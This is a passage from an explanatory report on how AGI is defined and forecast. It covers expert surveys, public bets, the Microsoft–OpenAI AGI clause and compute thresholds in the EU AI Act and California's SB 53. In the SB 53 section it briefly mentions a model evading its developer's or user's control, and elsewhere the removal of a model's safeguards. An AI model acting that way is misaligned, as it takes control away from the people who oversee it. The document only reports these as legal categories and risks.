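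The definition can change again when someone reports the result. Sarma and colleagues describe the tasks milestone as AI able to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts had tightened the definition in 2016 partly because it feared people had taken earlier versions to mean a fairly low level of ability.

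### What newer surveys found

The dates 2047 and 2116 reflect what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and some of their expectations already look wrong. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054; AI solved one in September 2026.

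The most careful recent question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and successful forecasters who answer questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The panel estimated whether and when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists.

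The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not an even chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which on the experts' figures is sometime between 2050 and 2065. These calculations are rough because medians from a group don't combine exactly, but the article's headline finding could easily mislead someone who skipped the word "conditional".

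Even this article defines the milestone in two ways. A footnote describes it as a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a harder standard to meet than the 90th percentile. Neither definition includes physical work, so it would be wrong to conclude that experts have moved their date from 2047 to 2050.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, from a survey that attracted enthusiasts who had chosen to forecast the previous year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* likens these respondents to junior AI professionals who think such AI might have horrible consequences. The twenty-year gap between 2030 and 2050 therefore reflects who was asked as well as how the question was worded.

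A summary can also misstate a survey result, as happened when the expert panel launched. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but also certain that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would have answered 23%. A reader pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its wording.

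### Two forecasts from Google DeepMind

In autumn 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis said that same autumn that he expects AGI in two to three years, which Kanchwala translates as roughly 2028 or 2029. The two men may not disagree, although Legg sounds more optimistic.

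Legg and Hassabis seem to be forecasting different events. Legg has used "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that can also match the feats of exceptional people. Hassabis's stricter definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities, is closer to Legg's full AGI. If Legg thinks full AGI will come two years after minimal AGI, he would give full AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, which fits Hassabis's forecast well.

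Hassabis also gave a range of dates without a probability. "Two to three years" could be his single most likely period, or one he is 90% sure of. If he means that even minimal AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2027, he does disagree with Legg.

An interviewer could find out by asking both men how likely each kind of AGI is by 31 December 2027. Neither man should rate full AGI as more likely than minimal AGI, since a system with the full range of abilities also has the typical ones. The interviewer would also have to say whether a system inside a company's laboratory counts.

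Hassabis has proposed a test that would make part of his forecast easier to check. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They would still need to specify whether the training data includes journals from 1911, because Einstein published a paper that year arguing that gravity bends light, which would give the system a considerable head start.

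Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite different earlier forecasts by Hassabis, so it is unclear how far his forecast has moved. A written question with a fixed date would have prevented that confusion.

### Writing a question that can be settled

A question can be settled only if it specifies an event, a source, a deadline, rules for edge cases and a judge. The forecasting survey in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) specified several of these in one sentence, which asked people to predict the best score that would be reached by 31 December 2025 on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", a set of machine-learning problems. The word "original" excludes any tasks added later, which might be easier or harder.

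Suppose two members of a school board disagree about whether AI will "soon be marking exams". They first have to agree on what event would count. Machines have scanned multiple-choice papers for decades, so they settle on essays. They also decide that a trial counts only if its marks affect pupils' grades.

Next they need a source that will still exist and will report whether the event happened. News stories are a poor choice, because a newspaper will report the first exam marked by AI but probably won't report that no such exam took place. The exam regulator's annual report is better. The deadline has to leave time for the report to be published, since a report about summer exams may not appear until winter.

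Edge cases are easiest to find by imagining that one side has just lost and is looking for an excuse. If a teacher checked a few of the essays, did AI mark the exam? If the regulator has been abolished, who wins? The board members agree on the following question:

> Will an exam board issue final grades in summer 2029 for a national essay paper that AI marked? The paper still counts if people checked up to one script in twenty, excluding appeals. The answer will come from a report published by the exam regulator, or its successor, by 31 March 2030. If no such report describes how the board marked the paper, the answer is no. A retired examiner chosen by both sides will settle disputes.

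They could now each give a probability or bet money on the event. If both say 30%, they learn that they agree about it, and their disagreement may be about something else.

### Odds on a gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, debated in late 2021 how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. Christiano expected fast but fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change might come abruptly, with few economic signs beforehand. They struggled to find a bet because both views were consistent with much the same events in the years before the change.

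They eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a February 2022 post, Christiano recorded their odds that an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

An existing AI challenge based on the olympiad required developers to release their system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this rule could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed, so he forecast only whether the ability would exist.

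The event they had forecast happened at the last of the four olympiads, in 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 and met the gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so his forecast was better. But 35 was the minimum score for gold that year, and that system would have missed the standard with one point fewer.

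A different wording would also have favoured Christiano, who had separately given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems in 2025 but failed on the sixth, which is generally the hardest. Its performance therefore supported his forecast about the hardest problem but counted against his other one.

### Eight tasks out of ten

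Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, made their bet in December 2024. If AI systems can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide. At those stakes, Brundage would expect to come out ahead only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

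The tasks are:

1. Understand a new film well enough to explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without obvious inventions.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
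8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

The bet is still open, with just over a year to go. AI has made the most obvious progress on the tasks that a computer can mark. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that AI can do the video-game task, though ARC-AGI-3's games are simpler than most commercial ones. Astra also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is strong evidence for the last task, but that task requires AI to formalise "any" proof, and this is only one.

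If the terms of a bet use a word such as "reliably", the people judging it have to decide how many errors to allow. Some would accept a system that invents a court case in one legal brief out of 200, and others would reject it. The terms would be clearer if they gave the number of briefs and the number of errors allowed.

The three prize-level tasks (the book, the screenplay and the discovery) could decide the bet. If the judges reject all three, AI can complete at most seven tasks and Marcus wins, so Brundage needs at least one of them. The discovery looks like his best chance, given AI's recent mathematical proofs. But there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the bet also requires the discovery to change how scientists think and to be made with little or no human involvement. Two judges could agree on what AI has done but disagree on who wins, if one accepts a great proof as a Nobel-level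 discovery and the other insists on physics or medicine.

### Betting on office jobs

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". He gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also forecast the time from then until AI was actually doing half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten.

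One reader replied that if Alexander was right about 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet in which Alexander would either gain $3,000 or lose $1,000. Those odds are fair for an event with a 25% chance, but Alexander had given 25% to AI having the ability, not to employment collapsing. If the two are independent, his 25% for AGI by 2027 and his 25% for adoption within three years imply about a 6% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030 along that path. Someone who accepted the reader's odds on an event with a 6% chance would lose about $750 on average.

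Another participant suggested unemployment among college graduates as a measure, and was willing to bet $10 against $10,000 that the rate, then about 3%, would be above 20% on 31 December 2027. Unemployment is an attractive proxy because governments publish it regularly and neither side controls it. But the bet makes sense for anyone who puts the chance above about 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a forecast of 25% is sensible.

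A recession could also raise unemployment even if AI played no part, so another reader proposed checking whether productivity rose at the same time. Unemployment could also stay low while AI did most of a job's tasks, because firms might hire more people for the rest. Graduates who lost office jobs might become plumbers, and the statistics would count them as employed.

A reader willing to stake $1,000 against $1 asked what counted as knowledge work, whether to count individual jobs or types of job, and what it meant to "replace" a worker. These were the right questions, but they were about a claim Alexander had not made, that AI would replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027. Another reader thought that Anthropic's Fable model already met Alexander's definition, and a third replied that it clearly did not. Those two could have bet on a test like the imaginary ministry's without waiting for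 employment to change.

Bettors would need separate questions about ability and use to test both parts of Alexander's forecast. The question about use could be whether the share of all paid working hours spent in a fixed list of office occupations falls by a quarter by 2035. This measure would still include losses not caused by AI, but it would also capture graduates who became plumbers instead of taking office jobs.

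### How much a settled bet proves

How much a bet's result should shift opinion on the larger dispute depends on how far apart the forecasts were. Suppose somebody thought Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views of AI were equally likely to be right, and took the chance of the gold medal to be 8% under Christiano's view and 16% under Yudkowsky's. The medal was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's view, so she should now favour his view by two to one, or about 67% to 33%. She would need five independent results this strong in total, all favouring the same view, to be more than 95% confident in it.

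If no AI had been able to win gold, she would have learned much less, because both men thought gold was unlikely. Christiano had given that outcome at least a 92% chance and Yudkowsky at most 84%, a ratio of only about 1.1.

Even the olympiad medal is evidence about the larger views only if the forecasts followed from them. Christiano could have been wrong about olympiad problems and right that AI will transform the economy gradually. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 suggests that accuracy on short-term questions is often unrelated to larger views, since people who expected human-level AI soon and people who expected it much later scored about equally well.

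A record of many settled forecasts can also mislead, depending on who chose the forecasts. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and marked only the olympiad medal forecast as correct. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Todd compared a different set of forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

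Both can be right, because the Ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, while Todd mostly used numerical forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. Neither set is a random sample of what people believed about AI.

Some disagreements also can't be settled with money. One of Alexander's readers joked that the $1,000 prize might be nearly worthless if AI did take everyone's jobs. People who disagree about such outcomes can bet on earlier signs if their views imply very different odds. If one view gives an event a 5% chance and the other gives it 80%, seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favor of the second view by 16, eight times the effect of the olympiad medal.

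## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

From 2019 to 2026, billions of dollars for Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, compared with at most $20,000 in Marcus and Brundage's bet on what AI can do by the end of 2027. Microsoft supplied money and computing power in return for rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, and the two companies agreed that some of those rights would end once OpenAI built AGI. They rewrote the terms several times, and outsiders know much more about some versions than others.

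| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Apparently OpenAI alone | The contract, released in court in 2026 |
| 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Apparently OpenAI alone | Press reports of unpublished documents |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, checked by an expert panel | Company statements |
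| April 2026 | None | Nobody needs to | Company statements, with the size of the cap from the press |

### "Pre-AGI" technology

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through OpenAI's web pages from then on. The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

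This is nearly the wording of OpenAI's charter, except that the charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a system". A collection of specialised programs that together did most jobs better than people might meet the charter's definition, but the contract seems to require a single program that can do this. Otherwise the contract had the same gaps as the charter. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such performance before the system was in use, or while legal or ethical worries slowed its use.

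OpenAI alone could apparently decide whether it had reached AGI, since it announced in 2025 that an outside panel would "now" verify its declarations. It also stood to gain from declaring AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology. Microsoft could have sued, but a judge would have had to decide what counted as "most" work.

Microsoft probably accepted these terms because AGI seemed remote. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI." The company's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected Microsoft to make its money mainly by selling cloud computing, which it could do for years before the clause mattered.

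Musk's 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, shows how the definition could be disputed. He alleged that OpenAI had already reached the threshold of AGI, citing, among other evidence, a statement by Microsoft scientists that GPT-4 could be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. That wording helped both Musk and Microsoft, because it called GPT-4 a version of AGI but an incomplete one. If a court had found that GPT-4 met the contract's definition, Microsoft's licence might not have covered the model it was building into its products.

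The court did not have to rule on this when Musk's claims against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. According to The Information, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

### $100 billion in profit

The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold for AGI. In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

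The figure seems to have come from what OpenAI had promised its investors, not from any level of intelligence. OpenAI had capped their returns, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in an early 2023 planning document, disclosed at the Musk trial, Microsoft aimed to get back $92 billion on about $13 billion. According to California Insider, that target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four such rises would have taken it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold was tied to the same cap, which the reports don't establish, it would have doubled without any change in what people meant by AGI.

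The reports allow two interpretations of the test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to do most economically valuable work better than people and also make the money. Willison treats the profit as the whole definition, which would mean that a chatbot that could not do most jobs would count as AGI if it could make enough profit from advertising. Under either interpretation, a system that could do every job would not count if cheap competitors kept OpenAI's profits below the required amount.

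The test was also hard to apply despite its round number, because the reported wording refers to the "ability to generate" profits. Accountants can audit profits that a company has already earned, but judging its ability to generate them would have required a forecast of prices, costs and competition. OpenAI would have had reason to produce a more optimistic forecast than Microsoft.

The profit test made sense as protection for investors, who would not want to lose their rights before OpenAI could pay them back. It gave Microsoft plenty of time, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030 regardless. If the companies had called the condition a "repayment threshold", people would have been less likely to mistake it for a statement about machine intelligence.

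### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had to make the declaration and the panel had to verify it, so Microsoft could not be cut off by surprise. The panel had no stated power to act before OpenAI made a declaration.

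A yes from the panel would have had three main effects:

- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud would lose the exclusive right to host the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20%.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

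If AGI had been found to have been reached, Microsoft would still have kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. Such a finding had become less drastic than in 2019, but it was still worth $2 billion to OpenAI for every $10 billion of revenue. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one.

The panel meant that OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of a question in which it had a large financial interest, but the announcement named no panellists and gave no criteria. If Agüera y Arcas and Bach had sat on the panel when it considered GPT-6 Astra, they would presumably have split, since they disagree about whether such systems are AGI, so the choice of panellists could largely have determined the verdict. The companies might also have argued over whether the panel could examine unreleased models, or whether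 a system had to be in use before it counted as AGI.

The heads of the two companies disagreed about AGI as much as any panellists might. Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder notes, and late that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI", according to Reuters. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10%. A panel could have ended the payments at once if it agreed with Altman that AGI had been built, but might never have ended them if it used Nadella's benchmark. Each man's opinion suited his company, though both may have been sincere.

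In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed, but they did not say what the definition was. Outsiders could not tell whether the panel would apply the 2019 wording, the profit test or both. The profit test had also become harder to interpret because OpenAI had given up its capped-profit structure.

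Another part of the October agreement used a measurable criterion, computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, saying only that they were well above the computing power then used to train leading models.

### Dates and a cap

On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed end dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and other commentators inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied.

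The companies did not announce the size of the cap, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* puts it at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. The two sides could still disagree about what counts as revenue, but accountants have long experience with that question, and nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI.

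Other industries had already learned to avoid vague triggers. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers agree to cover an insurer's losses from rare disasters in exchange for regular payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what their bond covered. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

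Microsoft and OpenAI went further than these industries and dropped the event. That made the contract easier to apply but gave up the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that can do every paid job, Microsoft will have rights to it for another four years.

The change also made talking about AGI less consequential. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI at the Astra launch in September would have brought in the panel and put Microsoft's payments in doubt. But the two companies had announced new terms by then, and a declaration would not have changed them.

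### Why the companies dropped it

Before the April deal, Reuters thought that the vague terms and the huge sums at stake made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. That is consistent with the companies' explanation that the new agreement would bring "certainty" and "greater predictability". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value a company that might owe Microsoft a fifth of its revenue or nothing, depending on a panel's opinion.

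However, vagueness can't explain why the companies dropped the clause when they did. It had been vague since 2019, and they kept it in October 2025 and reaffirmed it two months before dropping it. OpenAI's partnership with Amazon was more recent, announced on 27 February, the same day as the joint statement. Under the partnership, Amazon's cloud would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft feared sales through Amazon would breach the Azure contract, and that this prompted the new talks.

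The immediate dispute may have been about the word "stateless". In the joint statement, Microsoft insisted that Azure would host all "stateless" API calls to OpenAI's models, even those resulting from work with Amazon. A stateless service handles each request without remembering earlier ones. OpenAI and Amazon were developing what they called a "Stateful Runtime Environment". Lawyers could have argued at length about the boundary between the two kinds of service, whatever they thought about AGI.

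There were other commercial reasons for the April terms. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly approving what was already happening. One analyst she quotes thought the change would ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft. Another said Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

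These reasons explain why Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, after which an AGI verdict could no longer end them. The companies could still have left the revenue share tied to the panel. Instead, Microsoft got payments that no declaration could stop, and OpenAI got a limit on how much it would pay. The vague definition probably made this trade more attractive. But even with a perfectly clear definition, neither company would have known when AGI would arrive, and a fixed date removes that uncertainty too.

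### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Amazon's contract with OpenAI may still use the term AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI listed its shares or reached an AGI milestone. The terms were still under negotiation. OpenAI later confirmed the amounts but said only that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire found that Amazon's regulatory filing blacked out the milestone, so the link to AGI rests on The Information's report.

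After the deal, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer made agreements that stop at AGI, because he considered AGI a "near-term thing". A payment due at AGI would be consistent with that policy.

Amazon has since paid the rest. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had not gone public by then and that Amazon gave no reason for paying. Amazon and OpenAI may have agreed that OpenAI had met an AGI milestone, Amazon may have waived the condition, or the condition may have been something else.

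## Thresholds in laws and company safety policies

Microsoft and OpenAI could drop their AGI clause whenever both wanted to. A law is harder to change, and it applies to companies that never agreed to its wording. Its drafters therefore have to decide early whether to define a term in the text or leave its meaning to whoever judges each case.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the first option a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what "reasonable" meant only when a court judges her driving. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to use because people have to guess how a court will interpret them and the court then has to decide. People are also more likely to behave as the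 lawmaker intended if they can find out cheaply what a rule requires.

Suppose a precise definition of a regulated AI model costs a government €2 million more to prepare than a vague one, but saves €20,000 in legal advice each time a developer has to work out whether a model is covered. The savings equal the extra cost after 100 models. A law that covers thousands of small developers will reach that number quickly, but one that covers ten models a year will take a decade, by which time the definition will probably be out of date. The economic case for a precise definition is therefore weaker for the few most advanced models than for ordinary ones.

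### Naming what carries the risk

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argued that regulators should not use the term "AI" to define what their rules cover. It said a legal definition should not cover too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI clearly met only the last of these six requirements. For example, a definition based on achieving goals covers a harmless game-playing program but leaves out a driverless car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal.

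Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed experts and read policy documents for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. They found that AI researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, whereas policymakers compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. Definitions based on human comparison best fit hypothetical future machines, so a law that uses one may miss software already in use.

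Schuett recommended starting from the risk and naming the designs, uses or abilities that cause it. None of these is enough alone. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move objects, but nobody would regulate them the same way. He therefore suggested combining designs, uses and abilities, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

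He doubted that anyone could define the generality of AGI precisely enough for a law, and suggested regulating abilities that might lead to it. His example was recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition also covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself, so it fails his first requirement. But company safety policies have since come to include watching for AI that speeds up AI research.

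### The EU's two thresholds

The main thresholds in the EU's AI Act measure the amount of computation used to train a model, which Schuett did not propose. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

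That definition is a standard, and the Act adds a rule to make it usable. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The legal criteria for doing so, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, also begin with measures of size, namely the model's number of parameters, training data and training compute.

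The Act also distinguishes general-purpose models from other models, describing a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test because officials concluded that they could not feasibly list the tasks. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

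The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A system that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model counts as one even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold before it took effect, after deciding that its smaller example models, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the law was meant for. The definition in the Act stayed the same, but far fewer developers had to consider whether their models met it.

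### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For most language models, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's higher threshold.

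A regulator can check the result against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A hundred thousand such chips reach 10^26, the usual American threshold, in the same time. According to Jensen Huang, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. A month of training at that speed per chip would have taken it past both thresholds.

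Outsiders can also make rough estimates of training compute. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. More than a third of the candidates were therefore uncertain, but few definitions of AGI would allow even that much agreement. A 20% error in an estimate matters only if the model is close to the threshold.

### Why compute and ability come apart

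Compute is easy to check because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, but the relationship between the two changes as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a 2026 model could match one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would not trigger the presumption.

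Changes made after training can also affect what a model can do, with little or no extra training compute. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, although its training compute hadn't changed. A company can remove the safeguards from someone else's model with far less compute than was used to train it. Yet the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

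How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to catch every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because smaller training runs will produce that ability as training becomes more efficient. If they want to catch only the most advanced models, it should rise, because the leading companies keep using more compute.

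The EU AI Act mostly uses its threshold to identify the most advanced models. The Commission says it expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. A developer whose model would have led the world in 2024 can now argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. That argument may succeed even if the model is as dangerous as it was in 2024, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

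### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (archived copy: AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, and left those risks to future legislation.

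The law also uses numbers to define "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's drafters merged a separate term from an earlier version, "dangerous capabilities", into this definition.

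Numerical thresholds don't remove every argument. If an AI agent stole $2 billion through thousands of small frauds, lawyers could argue over whether the frauds were a "single incident". But that is a recognisable question with evidence to examine, and it is easier to answer than whether the agent was "dangerous AI".

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explains how it will respond if a model reaches them. The law itself does not set the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may withhold trade secrets and some other information, but it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids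 large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### AGI as a committee's subject

The US defence act for 2026 uses the contested term AGI. Section 1535 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and form a policy for systems more advanced than any in existence, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

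The section defines "innovation ecosystem" and, by referring to an earlier act, "artificial intelligence", but it does not define "artificial general intelligence". The committee's members could find at their first meeting that they disagree about what the term means, as the players in RAND's wargames did.

Leaving AGI undefined does less damage here than it would in a contract or a criminal law, because nobody is fined if the committee misjudges what AGI is, and the committee can choose a definition that suits its work. A more immediate problem may be whether that work gets done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the deadline was 1 April. The committee has no budget or staff of its own, and its report is due on 31 January 2027.

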